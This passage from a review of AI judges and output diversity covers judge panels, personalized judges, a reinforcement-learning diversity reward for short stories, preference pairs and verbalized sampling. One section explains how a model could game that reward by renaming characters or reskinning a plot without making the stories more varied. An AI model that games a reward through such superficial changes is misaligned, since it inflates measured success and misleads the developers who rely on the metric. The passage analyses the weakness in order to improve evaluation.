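| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging clearly reduces noise. Two judges were enough to beat one person on task quality, which raters could largely verify, but no number of judges would quite match one person on the other two criteria. The shortfall is small, but matching one person is a low standard for a panel that is supposed to represent many people.

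Fine-tuning judges did not solve the problem either. On a set of health questions, three fine-tuned judges used a much wider range of scores than before, but their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Giving one of these judges human-rated examples as it scored raised its correlation to 0.18. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore advise developers whose panels fail this kind of check to add human-rated examples instead of more judges.

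### Judges fitted to one person

Another approach is to have an AI judge imitate particular people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 choices between pairs of chatbot replies from 32 trained annotators, who could also choose "neutral". The annotators then watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. To predict a person's new choice, an AI judge reads up to eight of that person's earlier decisions, with or without the explanations. It first predicts whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which reply they would prefer.

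The best setting used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples and the spoken explanations. It correctly predicted 58.1% of choices about harmlessness, up from 48.2% for the same model without examples, and 55.8% of choices about helpfulness, up from 50.0%. Averaged over all 64 settings, the gains were only 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points. Examples from the person whose choices were being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, so some of the benefit was personal.

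However, PersonaJudge was not significantly better than the much simpler method of always guessing the label that a person chose most often. When a person departed from the majority, it was right 36% to 37% of the time, while random guessing among three labels would score 33%. This is disappointing because a personal judge could do most to widen the range of answers in these cases. People who often disagreed with the majority were also harder to imitate overall.

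The explanations were the most useful addition, but they took about five times as long to collect as the records of clicks and reading time. Adding those records often made predictions worse. He and colleagues suggest using such judges to supply rewards for individual people, but they tested only predictions.

### A reward for variety

Developers can also leave the judge's taste alone and pay the model for producing different answers. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) did this with two small open models. They first trained each base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then added back 60% of the difference between the base model's weights and those of its instruction-tuned version, so that it would follow instructions again. Reinforcement learning then repeated these steps:

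1. The model writes ten stories for one prompt.
2. An AI judge and some simple rules check whether each story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no remarks about the writing task. The share of checks that a story passes is its quality score, Q. A badly flawed story, such as one that is incoherent or far too short, gets −1.
3. The AI judge labels each story's genre, style and tone and lists its named characters and places. The story earns a mark from 0 to 1 for how much it adds to the group's variety in each of these four respects. The average is its diversity score, D.
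4. If Q is below 2/3, the reward is Q. Otherwise, the reward is Q + D.
5. GRPO, the method that compares rewards within a group of answers, makes the stories with higher rewards more likely.

The mark for style shows how the reward favours a rare kind of story. There are three styles: descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy. The most even division of ten stories gives each style three or four. If n stories in the group share a style, each of them earns:

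S = 1 − min(|n − 3|, |n − 4|) / 6

A small further deduction applies when too many styles have the same count. If eight stories are descriptive, one is action-focused and one is mostly dialogue, each descriptive story earns 0.33 and each of the others earns 0.67. Training then makes the rarer styles more common until the group is balanced. At that point their advantage disappears, which does not happen with an ordinary reward gap.

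The threshold in step 4 prevents the model from earning a diversity reward with nonsense, but it is fairly lenient. A story that fails one of the three checks but has a diversity score of 0.9 earns 1.57, more than a story that passes every check but scores 0.5 for diversity. The quality score does not depend on whether a story is moving or original, so the judge's literary taste has little influence, but a dull story can earn full marks for quality.

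The average diversity score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 for the Llama model's stories and from 0.43 to 0.61 for the Gemma model's. Average quality rose in both models, mainly because more stories were complete. Diversity also increased on a separate measure based on numerical representations of the stories' meaning. By that measure, training raised the variety of the Llama model's stories from 42% to 76% of that of human stories written for the same prompts.

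The model needed both the early training on fiction and the reinforcement learning. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the ordinary Llama model, its diversity score reached only 0.45, probably because the model seldom wrote unusual stories that training could reward. After fiction training alone, only 11% of stories were complete.

### Changing the names and keeping the plot

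A model can satisfy a diversity reward with superficial changes. In the short-story experiment, a quarter of the diversity score depends on names. A story's mark for names is:

N = (1 − average share of the other stories that contain each name)^5

Suppose a story has two characters, one of them named Elara. That name appears in six of the other nine stories, and the other character's name appears in none. The average share is 0.33, so the mark is 0.67 to the fifth power, or 0.13. Replacing "Elara" with a name that no other story uses raises the mark to 1 and the total diversity score by 0.22, without changing the plot. A model could probably get a different genre label just as easily, by moving the same plot to a spaceship.

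Rewarding distance in meaning does not remove the problem. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained another version of the Llama model with that distance as the only reward. The distance between its stories rose from 0.13 to 0.23, but their score for variety of style fell from 0.29 to 0.24, below that of the original model.

Human readers are the best check. Three evaluators rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, and the new method's sets averaged 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.82 and 2.95 for two rival training methods. Readers would probably notice if only the names changed, so the model had probably done more than that. The evaluators did not see stories from the original model, but the rival that received 2.82 was about as varied as the original by the automated score. This is some indirect evidence that the new method really improved on the original model.

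### Preference pairs that favour the rare answer

Developers can pursue the same aim through the data for direct preference optimisation. They can sample many answers, keep those that pass a quality check, and pair a rare one as the chosen answer with a common one as the rejected answer. This method needs no separate diversity score during training, but it depends heavily on the quality check. If an AI judge does the check and underrates unusual answers, it will exclude some of the best ones from the pairs.

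Fixed pairs can also overcorrect. Suppose a model writes the river metaphor 19 times as often as the landlord, and the landlord is the preferred answer in 60% of the new pairs. With a KL weight of 0.1, perfect training raises the landlord's share from 5% to 75%. With a weight of 0.05, it raises the share to 99.4%, so the model repeats the landlord instead of the river. A developer would need to keep remeasuring which answers are rare as the model changes, as the short-story method does with every group.

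In the short-story experiment, a competing 2025 method called Diversified Direct Preference Optimization produced the stories that differed most in meaning, but only 1.7% of them were complete, and people rated their quality 1.79 out of 5. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos ran the method themselves on a small model, so these results may not show what it can do when its designers tune it.

### Asking for several answers at once

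Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability. The prompt can ask for samples from the full range of answers or only for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10. Zhang and colleagues introduced the method along with their typicality equation. They argue that a model asked for one joke will most likely give its most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution will most likely give a varied list.

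In Zhang and colleagues' tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary request. They also used a poetry task to track the diversity of one model, Tulu 3 70B, through its training. After direct preference optimisation, the model kept 24% of the base model's diversity with ordinary requests and 67% with verbalized sampling. The often-quoted claim that verbalized sampling recovers about two thirds of the base model's diversity therefore comes from one model and one task.

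People confirmed that the answers were more varied. For each task, 30 annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Ordinary request | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list without probabilities gave 93% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so the probabilities seem to matter more for some tasks than others. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that requesting all the answers at once produced a more varied set than requesting one or two at a time. This fits the idea that part of the benefit comes from asking for several answers together.

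Verbalized sampling also has drawbacks. Quality fell in some tests, especially with smaller models, and someone who wants one story has to generate five and choose one. The method doesn't change the trained model or the judge. If an AI judge makes the choice, the narrowing can return. For example, if nearly every list of metaphors about time includes a river, a judge that ranks the river first could pick it nearly every time.

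Other methods work at the same stage. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* tells a model to write a random string and derive its answer from it, for example by choosing heads if the string has an even number of letters. Sakana AI reports less biased coin flips and more varied answers on NoveltyBench. Liu and colleagues trained a program to choose which of 18 models should answer each question. It scored 26.3% on their combined measure of variety and quality, against 23.8% for the best single model. Always choosing the best model for each question would have scored 33.0%. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a model's layers to their state before preference training. This increased variety even when the researchers also used verbalized sampling.

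### Who measured the improvement?

If researchers use the same AI judge to help widen a model's range of answers and then to measure the result, the judge's blind spots can affect both steps. Some studies avoid this problem better than others.

| Remedy | How the researchers measured success | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional judges (Chen and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues) | Match with human ratings | The ratings came from people |
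| PersonaJudge (He and colleagues) | Match with each person's choices | The choices came from people |
| Reward for varied stories (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos) | AI judge's labels and distance in meaning | Quality and diversity, against two rival methods |
| Verbalized sampling (Zhang and colleagues) | Distance in meaning for diversity, AI judge for quality | Diversity |
| Choosing among models (Liu and colleagues) | A classifier for distinct answers, reward model for quality | The classifier's accuracy |

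The evidence for the new judges is the least circular, but it shows only that they can predict ratings. None of these experiments trained a writing model on the new judges' scores and then counted its answers. The short-story experiment did train a model, but an AI judge supplied most of the reward and most of the measurements. The judge's labels agreed with people's 90% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (92%). But training can favour the kinds of stories that the judge and people label differently, so people should check the labels again on the trained model's stories.

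The evidence for verbalized sampling is weakest on quality. An AI judge with a typicality bias would underrate the unusual answers the method is meant to produce, so its scores could show a loss of quality that people would not notice. It could also miss real faults in unfamiliar writing. An external test avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics questions, trained smaller models on them and used a program to check the smaller models' answers to standard tests. The added variety was useful, at least in mathematics. Average accuracy was 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling, 34.3% with those from plain lists and 30.6% with those from ordinary requests.

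### Proposals that still need a test

Developers already calibrate judges against answers scored by people, and they could add unusual essays that experts rated highly, each matched with a conventional essay that received the same expert score. If a judge's scores typically differ from the experts' by 150 points on a 1,000-point scale, 100 essays of each kind would give the average difference between the two kinds a standard error of about 21 points, small enough to reveal a 50-point penalty. The developer would have to replace the essays regularly, because a judge trained on them could learn their scores without becoming fairer to other unusual work. The experts would also need varied tastes, or the test would miss a preference they share with the judge. None of the studies in this section tried this check.

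They also did not test a reward that treats all acceptable answers equally. For such a reward, people would mark every verdict they found reasonable, as research on rating indeterminacy recommends, and a distributional judge would learn to predict the share of people who accept each answer. Any answer that at least 30% of people accept could then earn a reward of 1, and any other answer 0. If 90% accept the river and 40% accept the landlord, both would earn 1, so the reward would not favor one over the other.

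Such a reward would prevent further narrowing among acceptable answers but would not undo narrowing that had already happened. The cut-off would also exclude an answer that 29% of people accept, and on questions of fact it could let a popular mistake pass. A trial could train three copies of one model, one on this reward, one on an ordinary AI judge's score and one on human preferences. People would then rate the quality and variety of each model's answers.
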